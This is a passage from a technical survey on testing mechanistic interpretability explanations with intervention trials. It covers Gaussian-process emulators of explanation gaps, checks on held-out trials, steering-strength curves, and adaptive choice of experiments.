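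An additive map with 20 fitted numbers reached an R² of 0.983. Adding a term for each of the 28 pairs of layers raised R² to 0.984, but the average error became 0.3% larger, with a 95% interval from 3.6% larger to 5.7% smaller. The experiment detected no benefit from the pair terms, but it didn't quite rule out the 5% improvement that Erramilli had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

The test strength lies between the two fitted strengths, so the result supports interpolation but provides little evidence about stronger steering. The eight directions also represent the same contrast at different depths. Directions for unrelated concepts, or heads that can replace one another, might interact more.

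### What joint trials can't settle

Sparse recovery depends on having few large effects, and how many effects are large depends on the choice of coordinates. Erramilli shows this with small transformers compiled by Tracr to detect the token A followed by B. If one coordinate records "A followed by B", an additive map predicts the detector perfectly. If separate coordinates record "the previous token was A" and "the current token is B", an additive map explains only about half the variance, and adding their product makes the prediction perfect again. The network's computation is the same in both cases. A finding that "these components interact" therefore holds only for a particular choice of components, and we can't tell from the trials which choice is right.

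A map with thousands of columns can fit its training trials without capturing the components' real effects, so it must also be tested on held-out masks. These should include combinations that were rare in the training masks, or they will have the same confounds. Even then, the test covers only the step sizes, densities and prompts it includes.

Accurate control doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept, either. Another of Erramilli's small transformers modeled sequences from two independent hidden processes, and the aim was to control its estimate of one. Steering along a direction that mixed the two reduced the target error from 25.0 to 4.8, but it also doubled the unwanted movement in the estimate of the other, which measuring only the target would have missed.

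## Predicting untested interventions with an emulator

Even well-chosen trials leave almost all of the permitted range of interventions untested. An emulator fitted to the trial results can predict the outcomes of untested interventions. Additive and pairwise maps also predict untested combinations, but they assume a particular formula. A Gaussian process, the usual emulator for computer experiments, assumes only that nearby interventions have similar outcomes.

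### Emulating the gap

A researcher could emulate the network's response, such as a logit difference. To test an explanation, it is better to emulate the gap:

g(x) = explanation's prediction − network's output

Here x is the list of coefficients. In the two-coefficient example, the response rises with a over most of the square, whether or not the explanation is right. An emulator of the response needs trials just to learn this rise. The gap is zero everywhere outside the failing triangle, so a starting guess of zero is already correct there, and it also matches the claim under test.

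The researcher should fit the emulator to the signed gap, because the absolute value has an extra kink wherever the gap crosses zero and is therefore harder to predict. The researcher can still use the fitted emulator to calculate the probability that the gap exceeds a tolerance in either direction.

This has a precedent in engineering, where Bastos (2010) uses Gaussian processes to model "simulator discrepancy", the difference between a simulator's output and the physical process it imitates. Here, the explanation replaces the simulator and the network replaces the physical process. The emulator does not itself explain anything, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that it adds another layer of assumptions and uncertainty.

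### Mean, kernel and length scale

A Gaussian process treats the values of g at any set of points as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The researcher has to supply a mean, here μ = 0, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between any two points. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The prior standard deviation σ is the typical size of gap the researcher considers plausible before any trials. The length scale ℓ determines how far the result of one trial carries over to other points. With ℓ = 0.5, the correlation between two points is 0.98 at a distance of 0.1, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 1. Some studies define the length scale differently, so a value copied from another study may need converting. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) leaves the 2 out of the formula, so a length scale of 0.71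 in its notation is 0.5 here.

After n trials with results y₁, …, y_n, the prediction at a new point x has the mean and variance

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ (K + S)⁻¹ (y − μ)
v(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ (K + S)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the matrix of covariances between the tested points, and k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each tested point. S is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. If repeating a trial always gives the same result, these variances are zero and the emulator reproduces every result exactly.

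The formulas are easier to follow with a single noise-free trial. If its result is y₁ and its point has correlation r with x, then

m(x) = μ + r(y₁ − μ)
v(x) = σ²(1 − r²)

For a nearby trial, r is close to 1, so the prediction is close to y₁ and little variance remains. For a distant trial, r is close to 0, so the prediction stays near the starting guess.

### What the trials imply about the corner

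The true gap at (1, 1) is 1.5. Suppose the researcher sets σ = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. If trials raise only one coefficient at a time, the closest points to this corner are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at a distance of 1. For either point alone, r is exp(−2), or 0.135, which leaves 98% of the prior variance. The three-by-three grid of cell centres has a point at (5/6, 5/6), only 0.236 away. For this point alone, r is 0.895, which leaves about 20% of the variance. Including the other points in each design lowers both percentages.

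| Trials used | Variance left at (1, 1) | Predicted gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time, nearest only | 98% | 0 | −1.94 to 1.94 |
| one at a time, all | 96% | 0 | −1.92 to 1.92 |
| grid, nearest only | 20% | 0.45 | −0.43 to 1.32 |
| grid, all nine | 5% | 1.07 | 0.63 to 1.51 |

With this kernel, once the researcher has tested (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), more one-at-a-time trials along those two edges don't change the prediction at (1, 1), so 96% of the variance remains no matter how many are run. Under this emulator, the probability that the gap at the corner is larger than 0.75 in either direction is 44% after the one-at-a-time trials and 92% after the grid.

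The intervals also depend on σ. Software often estimates σ from the results, which is risky when most gaps are zero. After the one-at-a-time trials, every observed gap is zero, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ is also zero, and the emulator predicts with complete certainty that there is no gap anywhere. For the grid, the estimate is 0.79 and the interval becomes 0.72 to 1.41, which excludes the true gap. It is safer to set σ in advance, for example from the range of the network's response, and to try several values.

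The length scale matters even more. With σ = 1 and all nine grid results, the interval at the corner is −1.00 to 1.83 for ℓ = 0.25 and 1.46 to 1.61 for ℓ = 1. Both emulators reproduce the nine results exactly. The narrow interval happens to contain the true gap, but the emulator with ℓ = 1 also predicts a gap of 0.08 with a margin of 0.02 at (2/3, 2/3), where the true gap is zero. Nine trials are too few to determine the length scale. With σ fixed at 1, the results are most probable for a length scale just below 0.5. If σ is free, they are most probable for a length scale of zero, because one non-zero gap and eight zeros look like an isolated spike.

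An emulator's stated uncertainty therefore describes how much the gap could vary, assuming the gap resembles a draw from the chosen Gaussian process. If it doesn't, a 95% interval may cover the real gap far less than 95% of the time.

### Noise from sampled text

When the outcome is generated text, the noise variances in S are no longer zero. If a prompt produces a polite output with probability p and the researcher samples n outputs, the measured fraction of polite outputs has variance p(1 − p)/n. This variance is largest at p = 0.5, so the noise changes along the range as p changes, even if n is fixed. *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity*, from a textbook on emulators, describes methods that fit a second Gaussian process to the noise variance.

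Noise makes each trial less informative. If the grid result at (5/6, 5/6) had a noise variance of σ²/4, that trial alone would leave 36% of the variance at the corner instead of 20%. The formula for v(x) gives the uncertainty about the underlying average, so a researcher predicting a new noisy measurement has to add that measurement's noise variance.

### Checking the emulator on held-out trials

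The most direct check is to run trials that were not used to fit the emulator. Bastos and O'Hagan divide each prediction error by the emulator's stated standard deviation:

e = (y − m(x)) / √v(x)

If the emulator is valid, these standardised errors roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±2 should be uncommon. One held-out trial at (2/3, 2/3) would be enough to show that the emulator with ℓ = 1 is invalid, because its standardised error there is close to −10.

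Patterns in the errors help identify the fault. Several large errors with the same sign in one region suggest that the mean is wrong there. Large errors close to tested points suggest that the length scale is too long, and unusually small errors close to those points suggest that it is too short. If errors are large in one region and small elsewhere, the function probably changes faster in that region, which violates the assumption of a single length scale.

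Another check is interval coverage, the share of held-out results that fall inside their 95% intervals. Twenty results are too few to detect poor coverage reliably, because intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes will contain at least 18 of 20 independent held-out results 21% of the time.

Coverage also ignores correlations between errors. Suppose two held-out trials are so close together that the emulator's errors on them should have a correlation of 0.95. Errors of +1 and −1 standard deviations look ordinary separately, but they should almost never occur together. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account, is 40 for this pair, compared with an expected value of about 2.

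Bastos and O'Hagan show this with an artificial function of two inputs, using 20 trials to fit the emulator and 25 to check it. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 held-out results, and the sum of squared standardised errors was 24.4, close to the expected 25. But the squared Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, compared with an expected value of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.4. The length scales were too long, especially for the first input. After they refitted the emulator with the held-out trials and five new ones, the first input's length scale fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and a fresh check showed much less conflict between predictions and results.

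To find the source of such a conflict, they order the held-out points by repeatedly choosing the one that is most uncertain given those already chosen. They then look at the part of each error that the earlier errors don't predict. Large values early in the order suggest that σ is too small. Large values near the end suggest that the length scale is too long or the kernel is wrong.

A physics study, *Interpolating between small- and large-g expansions using Bayesian Model Mixing* (2022), found this kind of kernel problem. The distances were enormous with the squared-exponential kernel but about as large as expected with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. The check used only three held-out points, and part of the problem was numerical, because a very smooth kernel can make the covariance matrix nearly impossible to invert.

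Held-out trials have to cover the whole range of the claim. An emulator fitted to one-at-a-time trials would pass perfectly on further one-at-a-time trials, even if it failed elsewhere in that range. *Procedure*, the validation guide for the mogp-emulator emulation package, recommends choosing held-out points after fitting the emulator. If the researcher then adds those points to the fit, the new emulator has to be tested on another held-out set. The guide says that passing these checks doesn't prove an emulator valid.

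### Steering curves

Steering is the natural place to use an emulator on a language model because its coefficient is continuous. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the response for a simplified model. Steering along the difference between two average activations changes the probability of each token z to

p_z(α) ∝ p_z(0) e^{αM(z)}

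where M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after texts that express the concept than after texts that don't. A token becomes more likely while its M is above the current average over all tokens, and less likely once the average has overtaken it.

For example, suppose three tokens have M equal to 2, 1 and 0, and start with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. The second token's probability rises to 32% at α = 2.25, then falls to 6% at α = 5. A researcher who tested only α = 0 and α = 5 would conclude that steering slightly suppresses this token. The logit difference between any two tokens is linear in α in this model, so it's much easier to emulate than either probability.

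In the simplified model, the total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering coefficient increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly the same shape in eleven real models across twelve concepts, and also found that the probabilities of single tokens rise and then fall. The outputs of real models also level off at large coefficients, because the final normalisation step rescales the activation. The output then depends almost entirely on the steering direction rather than the prompt.

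Geometry explains much of this flattening. If a push is perpendicular to an activation and g times as long, the cosine between their sum and the push is g/√(1 + g²). This is 0.71 for g = 1 and 0.97 for g = 4, so pushing beyond that hardly changes the direction. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) measured this cosine for pushes through single neurons in six architectures and found that it matched the formula to two decimal places.

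Broader behaviours can also peak and then decline as the steering coefficient increases. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression usually peaked at low to moderate values, while coherence fell throughout the range. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that larger coefficients made a model ask more questions of the intended type, but large ones reduced its fluency. An explanation that predicts only the trait can therefore match the results up to coefficients at which the text is no longer usable.

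### How many coefficients studies report

Many studies test too few coefficients to show how the effect changes with the coefficient. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested four magnitudes in each direction, plus zero. The effects weren't monotonic over the full range, and some conditions broke down at the largest magnitude. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested nine strengths of a vector for German text on two models, but only one strength on two others.

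*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, searched 9 or 14 coefficients and then fixed one for each combination of method and model. This is reasonable for comparing methods at their chosen settings, but the results give little evidence about other coefficients. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried only the coefficients −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for each direction in one of its baseline methods.

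Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows what a few coefficients can hide. Researchers usually choose a coefficient in ordinary chat, but many models now run as agents that use tools over several turns. A simple explanation would be that the agent setting multiplies the effect of steering by a constant:

effect in agent setting = T × effect in chat

Pinto measured whole curves in both settings, with about 200 test items per curve. In all five cases suitable for the comparison, T was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. In one case on Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10.05 down to 0.835. T varies like this when a curve shifts along the coefficient axis. The effect reached half its maximum at a coefficient of 20.6 in the agent setting and 33.0 in chat, so at low coefficients the agent responded when the chat model hardly did. At high coefficients both had levelled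 off, and the ratio was close to 1.

A single proportional gain therefore fails. A sideways shift fitted better than a vertical rescaling in all five cases, though the curves also changed shape in three of them. The direction of the shift also differed between models. On Llama-3.1-8B the midpoint rose from 4.84 to 5.85, but the evidence for this rise is weaker because its interval included zero when Pinto excluded the coefficients judged too high to trust.

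Pinto required at least five coefficients in each setting, covering at least a fourfold range with the midpoint inside it. Only 1 of 25 pairs of curves from the preceding study met this rule. It is a sensible minimum for locating one midpoint, but five coefficients may still miss a narrow peak or a second change in behaviour.

### Where smoothness fails

For a fixed kernel, v(x) depends on the locations of the trials but not on their results, so the stated uncertainty is the same whether neighbouring results are identical or completely different.

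In the small 20° network from the background section, the output switches from "false" to "true" when the coefficient reaches 0.94. We code these outputs as 0 and 1 and use the same kernel with σ = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. Given only the trials at 0.75 and 1, the emulator predicts 0.51 at 0.875, with a 95% margin of only 0.09. The true output is 0, nearly twelve standard deviations below the prediction. Adding the trials at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would shrink the margin further.

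Language models can also switch abruptly from one behavior to another. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering produced nonsense or repetition. Individual responses were mostly either on topic or completely derailed, so an average score of 30 out of 100 can come from a mixture of good and useless responses, few of which score near 30. A normal distribution around the average describes such scores poorly.

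One of Pinto's cases shows how a regime change can distort a fitted curve. On OLMo-2-7B in the agent setting, the measured response was 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and −0.005 at 43. Only 23% of outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitted S-curve was inverted, with its midpoint at 37.1, between the two tested coefficients. By this fit, the agent's midpoint was 20.4 higher than the chat model's, but it was 3.6 lower when estimated from where the measured responses first crossed the halfway level. Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions.

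The scoring rule can also create jumps. Han and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to combinations of five steering coefficients, each between −2 and 2. They started with 50 points from a Sobol' sequence and used the emulator to choose another 350. Their score typically added 1 to 3 points for a gain on a question the model had answered wrongly, but subtracted about 20 whenever a previously correct answer became wrong. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025) similarly fitted a squared-exponential emulator to the sizes of activation edits, starting with ten trials. Both studies used the emulator to find a good setting, which can work even if the emulator's intervals are wrong. But apparently nobody has yet used such intervals to judge an explanation of a language model's internals at untested points.

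### Remedies for abrupt changes

The easiest remedy is to emulate a continuous quantity that determines when the output jumps. In the 20° network, the sum h₁ + h₂ changes linearly with the coefficient, and the output switches when the sum crosses 1.8. For a language model, the researcher can emulate the logit difference and then find where the preferred answer changes. It also helps to emulate coherence separately and restrict the claim to coefficients where the text remains usable.

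A rougher kernel helps with mild kinks. Han and colleagues used the Matérn-5/2 kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² (1 + √5d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) exp(−√5d/ρ)

where d is the distance between the points and ρ is the length scale. With ρ = 0.5, the nearest grid point leaves 29% of the variance at the corner of the two-coefficient example, compared with 20% for the squared-exponential kernel. Neither kernel represents a true jump.

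Other emulators let the smoothness vary:

- A local Gaussian process predicts each point from nearby trials only, so a jump in one region doesn't distort predictions elsewhere.
- A treed Gaussian process cuts the range into boxes and fits a separate emulator in each. The cuts usually follow single coefficients, so a slanted boundary such as a + b = 1.5 becomes a staircase unless the researcher adds a + b as an input.
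- A deep Gaussian process first passes the coefficients through another Gaussian process, which can stretch regions where the outcome changes quickly.

All three need trials on both sides of a change, so if every trial returns a gap of zero, none of them can find the failing triangle.

Conformal intervals don't require the kernel to be right. The researcher fits any emulator, draws n further trials for calibration, computes |e| for each, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For 95% intervals, the multiplier q is the value in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and the interval at a new point is m(x) ± q√v(x). These intervals require at least 19 calibration trials, and with exactly 19, q is the largest value.

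The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new trial with any calibration trial would not change their joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from the same intervention distribution, but not for a deliberately chosen corner, a new kind of prompt or a trial picked because the emulator was uncertain there. The 95% coverage is also an average over the distribution. In the two-coefficient example, the error exceeds 0.75 on only 3.1% of uniform draws, so the intervals could miss in all of these cases and still reach 95% coverage overall.

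### Untested points and untested prompts

An emulator of the average gap over many prompts can have very narrow intervals even if the gap differs greatly from prompt to prompt. If steering produces a gap of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average is exactly zero, but the explanation is wrong every time. It helps to write the gap for prompt p as

g(x, p) = f(x) + d_p(x)

where f is the average gap and d_p is that prompt's departure from it. Uncertainty about f at an untested coefficient shrinks as the researcher runs trials nearby. The spread of d_p is a property of the model and the prompts, and more trials only measure it more accurately.

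For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues estimated concept probabilities from 12 prompts at each coefficient, with 32 completions per prompt. Suppose the average probability is 0.5 and prompts differ with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of the average is about 0.062, mostly because there are only 12 prompts. Ten times as many completions per prompt would reduce it only to 0.058. Using 48 prompts with 8 completions each would reduce it to 0.037 with the same total number of completions. Neither change reduces the standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts, which matters if the claim has to hold for a new prompt as well as on average.

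Using the same prompts at every coefficient also makes the errors correlated. If those 12 prompts are unusually easy to steer, the results are too high along the whole curve. A diagonal noise matrix S treats these errors as independent, as if they would average out across coefficients, so the emulator's intervals become too narrow. The researcher can correct this by adding a covariance between trials that share a prompt, or by drawing new prompts for each coefficient. Reusing prompts is still better for comparing two coefficients, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

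## Choosing the next interventions from earlier results

A researcher can also use an emulator to decide what to test next. After each result, they update the emulator, score every untested point, and test the one with the highest score. Statisticians call this a sequential design. The right scoring rule depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

### A rule for each purpose

In the two-coefficient example, suppose the researcher has raised a in small steps with b at 0, then done the same for b with a at 0, and found a gap of zero every time. The emulator has the same settings as before (mean 0, σ = 1, ℓ = 0.5), and the tolerance t is 0.75.

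The simplest rule is to test the point with the largest predictive variance v(x), which suits a researcher who wants to leave no part of the range poorly known. David MacKay analysed it in 1992. In this example, the next trial is (1, 1), the point farthest from all the tested ones, and testing it exposes the error of 1.5. However, the rule tends to select edges and corners, because they have tested neighbours on fewer sides. With ten coefficients there are 1,024 corners, and steered activations are least typical there, so the researcher should apply the rule only within the realistic region.

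For a claim about the average gap, it makes more sense to choose the trial that most reduces the average variance over the range, as David Cohn and colleagues proposed in the 1990s. The expected drop from a trial at x is

A(x) = average over x′ of c(x, x′)² / (v(x) + s²)

where c(x, x′) is the covariance that remains between the two points after the trials so far, and s² is the noise variance of the new trial. This rule picks a point near (0.7, 0.7), which lowers the average variance by 78%, compared with 47% for the corner. But a + b is only 1.4 there, so the gap is zero and the failure stays hidden. Nearly half of the variance at (1, 1) remains.

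To find where the gap crosses the tolerance, the researcher needs points that are both uncertain and close to the crossing. The straddle rule, which Brent Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, scores them by

B(x) = 1.96√v(x) − | |m(x)| − t |

where m(x) is the predicted gap.

The last purpose is to find the largest gap. Expected improvement, which Jones, Schonlau and Welch popularised in 1998, is the average amount by which a trial should beat the largest gap found so far, g\*:

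EI(x) = (m(x) − g\*) Φ(Z) + √v(x) φ(Z), with Z = (m(x) − g\*) / √v(x)

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density function of the standard normal distribution. The researcher applies the rule to both g and −g to cover gaps in both directions.

| Purpose | Rule | Next trials in the example |
|---|---|---|
| leave nothing poorly known | largest variance | (1, 1), (0.62, 0.62), (1, 0.5) |
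| estimate the average gap | largest drop in average variance | (0.7, 0.7) |
| find where the gap crosses 0.75 | straddle | (1, 1), (0.62, 0.62), (1, 0.66) |
| find the largest gap | expected improvement on the gap | (1, 1), (1, 0.75) |
| find the strongest output | expected improvement on the output | (1, 0.27) |

Three of the rules start at (1, 1) because the predicted gap is zero everywhere, so only the variance differs between points. The straddle rule then moves towards the true crossing, which meets the edge at (1, 0.75). The search for the largest gap stays near the corner, so it could easily miss a second failure elsewhere with an error of 1, which would also exceed the tolerance.

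### Trials that separate rival explanations

When several explanations fit the results so far, the most useful trial is one for which they predict different outputs. For example, y = 2a and y = 2a − ab give the same output on every one-at-a-time trial. They differ by ab, which is largest at (1, 1), where they predict 2 and 1 respectively. The network outputs 0.5 there, so this trial refutes both.

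Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, automate this for simulated agents that learn from rewards. Their system fits a set of small neural networks to the data, each of which serves as a hypothesis about how the agent learns. It then searches for the experiment with the highest disagreement:

disagreement = average over pairs i ≠ j of (ℓ_ii − ℓ_ij)

Here ℓ_ij is the average log-probability that hypothesis j assigns to behaviour simulated from hypothesis i. After running the experiment, the system fits new hypotheses and repeats. The system needed 5 to 10 times fewer experiments than random choice to recover the agents' behaviour and structure.

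*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) compares several ways of choosing experiments in simulated chemistry. The task is to identify which of 20 reaction mechanisms produced the data, using five experiments. A rule that simulates all 20 mechanisms and picks the experiment expected to separate them best had the highest accuracy. The strongest language-model agent did less well, but it beat both a fixed Latin hypercube and a Gaussian-process search that had no access to the mechanisms' predictions. This suggests that it is useful to write down competing explanations. However, the true mechanism was always among the 20, and an interpretability researcher can't assume that any candidate explanation is right.

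### Why steering searches are a biased sample

Many steering studies search for the coefficients that work best. In the example, the network's output reaches its maximum of 2 wherever a = 1 and b is at most 0.5. A search that only moves towards stronger outputs stops there and never enters the failing triangle.

Expected improvement explores a little more. With the same kernel, now fitted to the output, its next two trials are at (1, 0.27) and about (1, 0.14). At both points the output is 2 and the gap is zero. If a later trial lands in the failing triangle, the output there is lower, so the search is unlikely to return. Most of the record would therefore come from places where y = 2a is exactly right, and a fidelity score computed from it would be close to 1.

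Steer2Adapt, the method from Han and colleagues that combines five steering vectors, is a real example. It uses expected improvement to choose 350 of its 400 trials per random seed. For its purpose it works well, with an average improvement of 8.2% across nine tasks and three models. The resulting record would still be a poor basis for judging an explanation of how the five vectors act, for several reasons:

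- Most trials are near combinations that the emulator expects to score well.
- The heavy penalty for breaking a correct answer steers the search away from combinations that disrupt the model, which is where an explanation is most likely to fail.
- All trials use the same few examples, so they say little about other prompts.

The best combinations also suggest that the vectors interact. When the method searched for less biased answers, it turned the honesty vector up the most and turned the fairness vector down. An additive explanation could easily miss such interactions, and trials clustered around one optimum don't show how far the interactions extend.

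Reweighting can't correct such a record, because expected improvement always picks the single highest-scoring point, which gave most of the range no chance of being selected. The 50 initial points from a Sobol' sequence do cover the range, so a researcher could score an explanation on those alone. If they were independent random draws, they would have a 95% chance of catching a failure that covers about 6% of the range.

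*Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* has the same limitation, since it uses one fixed batch of examples and searches until the reward converges. The base version of the edited model also computes the reward, so a flaw shared by both models could affect both the search and its score. By contrast, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tries 20 evenly spaced coefficients for each task and keeps the best. Together, the 20 results would be a reasonable test of an explanation over that range, if the researcher saves all of them.

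The bias is worse when a search maximises faithfulness itself. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, warns that a circuit can reach high faithfulness and still be an artefact of the reward. It therefore checks whether the circuit contains components that human researchers had already found, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. Testing the circuit on trials that the search never used would also help, since a circuit could pass all three checks and still fail on rarer inputs.

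### Searching for inputs that break an explanation

Prompts have no natural coordinates like a and b, so researchers have searched for bad ones in other ways. Wang and colleagues used their explanation of the indirect-object task to design sentences that should cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes. The model identifies the right name partly by detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a second mention of the right name. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When they added another mention of the wrong name instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. The model's mistakes on these sentences support the explanation, which predicted them. A counterexample to an explanation is an input on which the model behaves in a way the explanation doesn't predict, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

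Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) appear to have done the first systematic search for such counterexamples in published circuits. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, they tested three circuits, combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors to make a million pairs per task. For each pair, they kept the circuit's activations from the prompt, took all other activations from the donor, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the full model's output.

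| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| naming the next parameter in a program's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| completing a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit were ordinary sentences, many involving a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The circuit that completes ranges of years gave the same most likely answer as the full model, even in its ten worst cases.

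This was a large random sample sorted by error, and no result influenced the next trial. The method also lets the donor differ from the prompt in object and place as well as in the names, which is a harder test than the original. The mean divergence is high, probably in part for this reason, so the indirect-object circuit fits these pairs poorly in general as well as at the extremes. The romantic sentences are also common. The dataset has eight equally likely objects, so a kiss or a necklace appears in about a quarter of the prompts. Scoring each object separately would probably have revealed the pattern with far fewer trials.

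Sampling can bound a high percentile of the error, but not its maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a researcher needs 1,049 independent draws to upper-bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the bound may be as loose as the sample's 99.5th percentile.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the search with a proof. They join the network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that no input within a given distance of a reference image makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance. Such a proof covers every point in a continuous region, which no set of trials can do. They report that even infinitesimal changes to the input can break circuits found by sampling. However, they tested the method on vision models standard in verification research, and the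 guarantee covers only regions around the chosen images.

### Language-model agents as experimenters

In more recent work, language models choose the tests. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent studies one component at a time. It proposes what the component does, then writes down a prediction, an intervention to test it, and the results that would support or refute it. The agent then writes and runs the code, and if the result refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another, taking the failed one into account. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose competing explanations of a feature and test them with targeted prompts. The resulting explanations were better than those written in a single attempt.

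Writing down in advance what would refute a hypothesis is good practice. The weak point of the component-by-component system is that the agent moves on as soon as a test supports the hypothesis. The same agent proposes the hypothesis and designs the test, so an easy test can end the investigation. In the two-coefficient example, an agent that tested y = 2a by raising a alone would find support and stop. Requiring some tests that the agent didn't choose would reduce this risk.

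### Adaptive sampling on network internals

In their benchmark study from July 2026, Méloux and colleagues name adaptive intervention sampling as future work, as a way to detect invalid explanations quickly. Asiaee tested a version of it in the same month, on the small network that classifies handwritten digits. Each trial swaps some hidden units between two images, and the sampler chooses which units to swap. Asiaee compared random swaps with two samplers that took 30% of their influence from a preference for certain units. One always preferred units with large outgoing weights. The other preferred units that had been involved in past failures, with a weight proportional to

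(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

for each unit, updated after every 100 trials.

| Sampler | Trials to show that fidelity is below 0.70 | Trials to show that fidelity is at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| random | 88 | 1,217 |
| prefers large outgoing weights | 201 | 1,708 |
| prefers past failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Each value is the median of five runs. The first column is for a poor explanation and the second is for a good one. Random sampling had the best median in both columns, although the sampler that learned from failures beat it in three of the five runs on the poor explanation.

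The first comparison provides little evidence about rare failures, because the poor explanation was wrong on about 45% of random trials and random sampling could find failures easily. The median run of the learning sampler ended at trial 118, only 18 trials after its first update. Adaptive sampling should help most when failures are rare but cluster together, and this experiment didn't include such a case. The second comparison shows that when an explanation is mostly right, oversampling suspected failures makes the corrected estimate noisier, so confirming a high score takes longer.

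The same weighting could be applied to groups of prompts. A group with 3 failures in 20 trials would have a weight of 4/22, and a group with no failures in 20 would have a weight of 1/22, so the first group would receive four times as many adaptive trials. The groups that Li and colleagues build from patching results would also work, because their classifier can identify new inputs that are likely to fall outside the region where the explanation holds. Nobody appears to have used the emulator-based rules to test an explanation of a language model's internals.

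### Running trials in batches

Researchers usually run many prompts or coefficients at once, because a GPU processes a batch much faster than the same trials one by one. Filling the batch with the highest-scoring points wastes most of it. After the one-at-a-time trials, for example, the points with the highest variance all lie next to (1, 1) and would give nearly the same information.

The largest-variance rule has an exact solution. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the trials are, so the researcher can add (1, 1) to the list, recalculate the variance without running that trial, and pick the next point. The resulting batch of (1, 1), (0.62, 0.62) and (1, 0.5) is the same as the rule would choose one trial at a time.

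The straddle rule and expected improvement also depend on the results. A common workaround is to treat the emulator's prediction for each chosen trial as its result while choosing the rest of the batch, then replace the predictions when the real results arrive. Small batches are safer because a long run of predicted results repeats any error in the emulator.

### When a wrong emulator traps the search

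All of these rules depend on the emulator's estimates of uncertainty. If the researcher estimates σ from results that are all zero, the emulator's uncertainty is zero everywhere, and the rules give no basis for choosing another intervention to test.

A length scale that is too long has a similar effect. With σ = 1 and ℓ = 2, the 95% margin at (1, 1) after the one-at-a-time trials is 0.43. A researcher who stops once every margin is below the tolerance of 0.75 would never test that corner, where the error is 1.5. With ℓ = 1, the margin is 1.24, so the search continues.

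Choosing interventions to separate rival explanations can also leave part of the input space untested. Suppose the researcher has tested only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two candidates are y = 2a and y = a + a². They agree at all three points and differ most at a = 0.5, whatever the value of b. The rule therefore doesn't favour raising b, and a trial at (0.5, 0) would support y = 2a. Éltető and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong model can bias data collection towards irrelevant parts of the range, and that random experiments sometimes do better.

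### When to stop, and how to split the budget

One confirmed exception refutes a claim that the gap never exceeds the tolerance. If the outcome is an average over prompts or sampled text, confirming an exception requires repeating the trial with new prompts or samples, because the largest of many noisy results is likely to be an overestimate. If the outcome is a logit difference on a fixed prompt, one run is enough. The researcher may still want to keep testing to find out how large the failing region is.

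If no trial has found an exception, the researcher can stop when the emulator's margins are below the tolerance everywhere. In the example, after the trials at (1, 1) and (0.62, 0.62), the margin at (1, 0.5) is still 0.91, so the researcher needs at least one more trial. This stopping rule is only as reliable as the kernel. For a claim about an average, the researcher needs a confidence sequence, which allows repeated checks of the results. A low expected improvement is a reason to stop optimising, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

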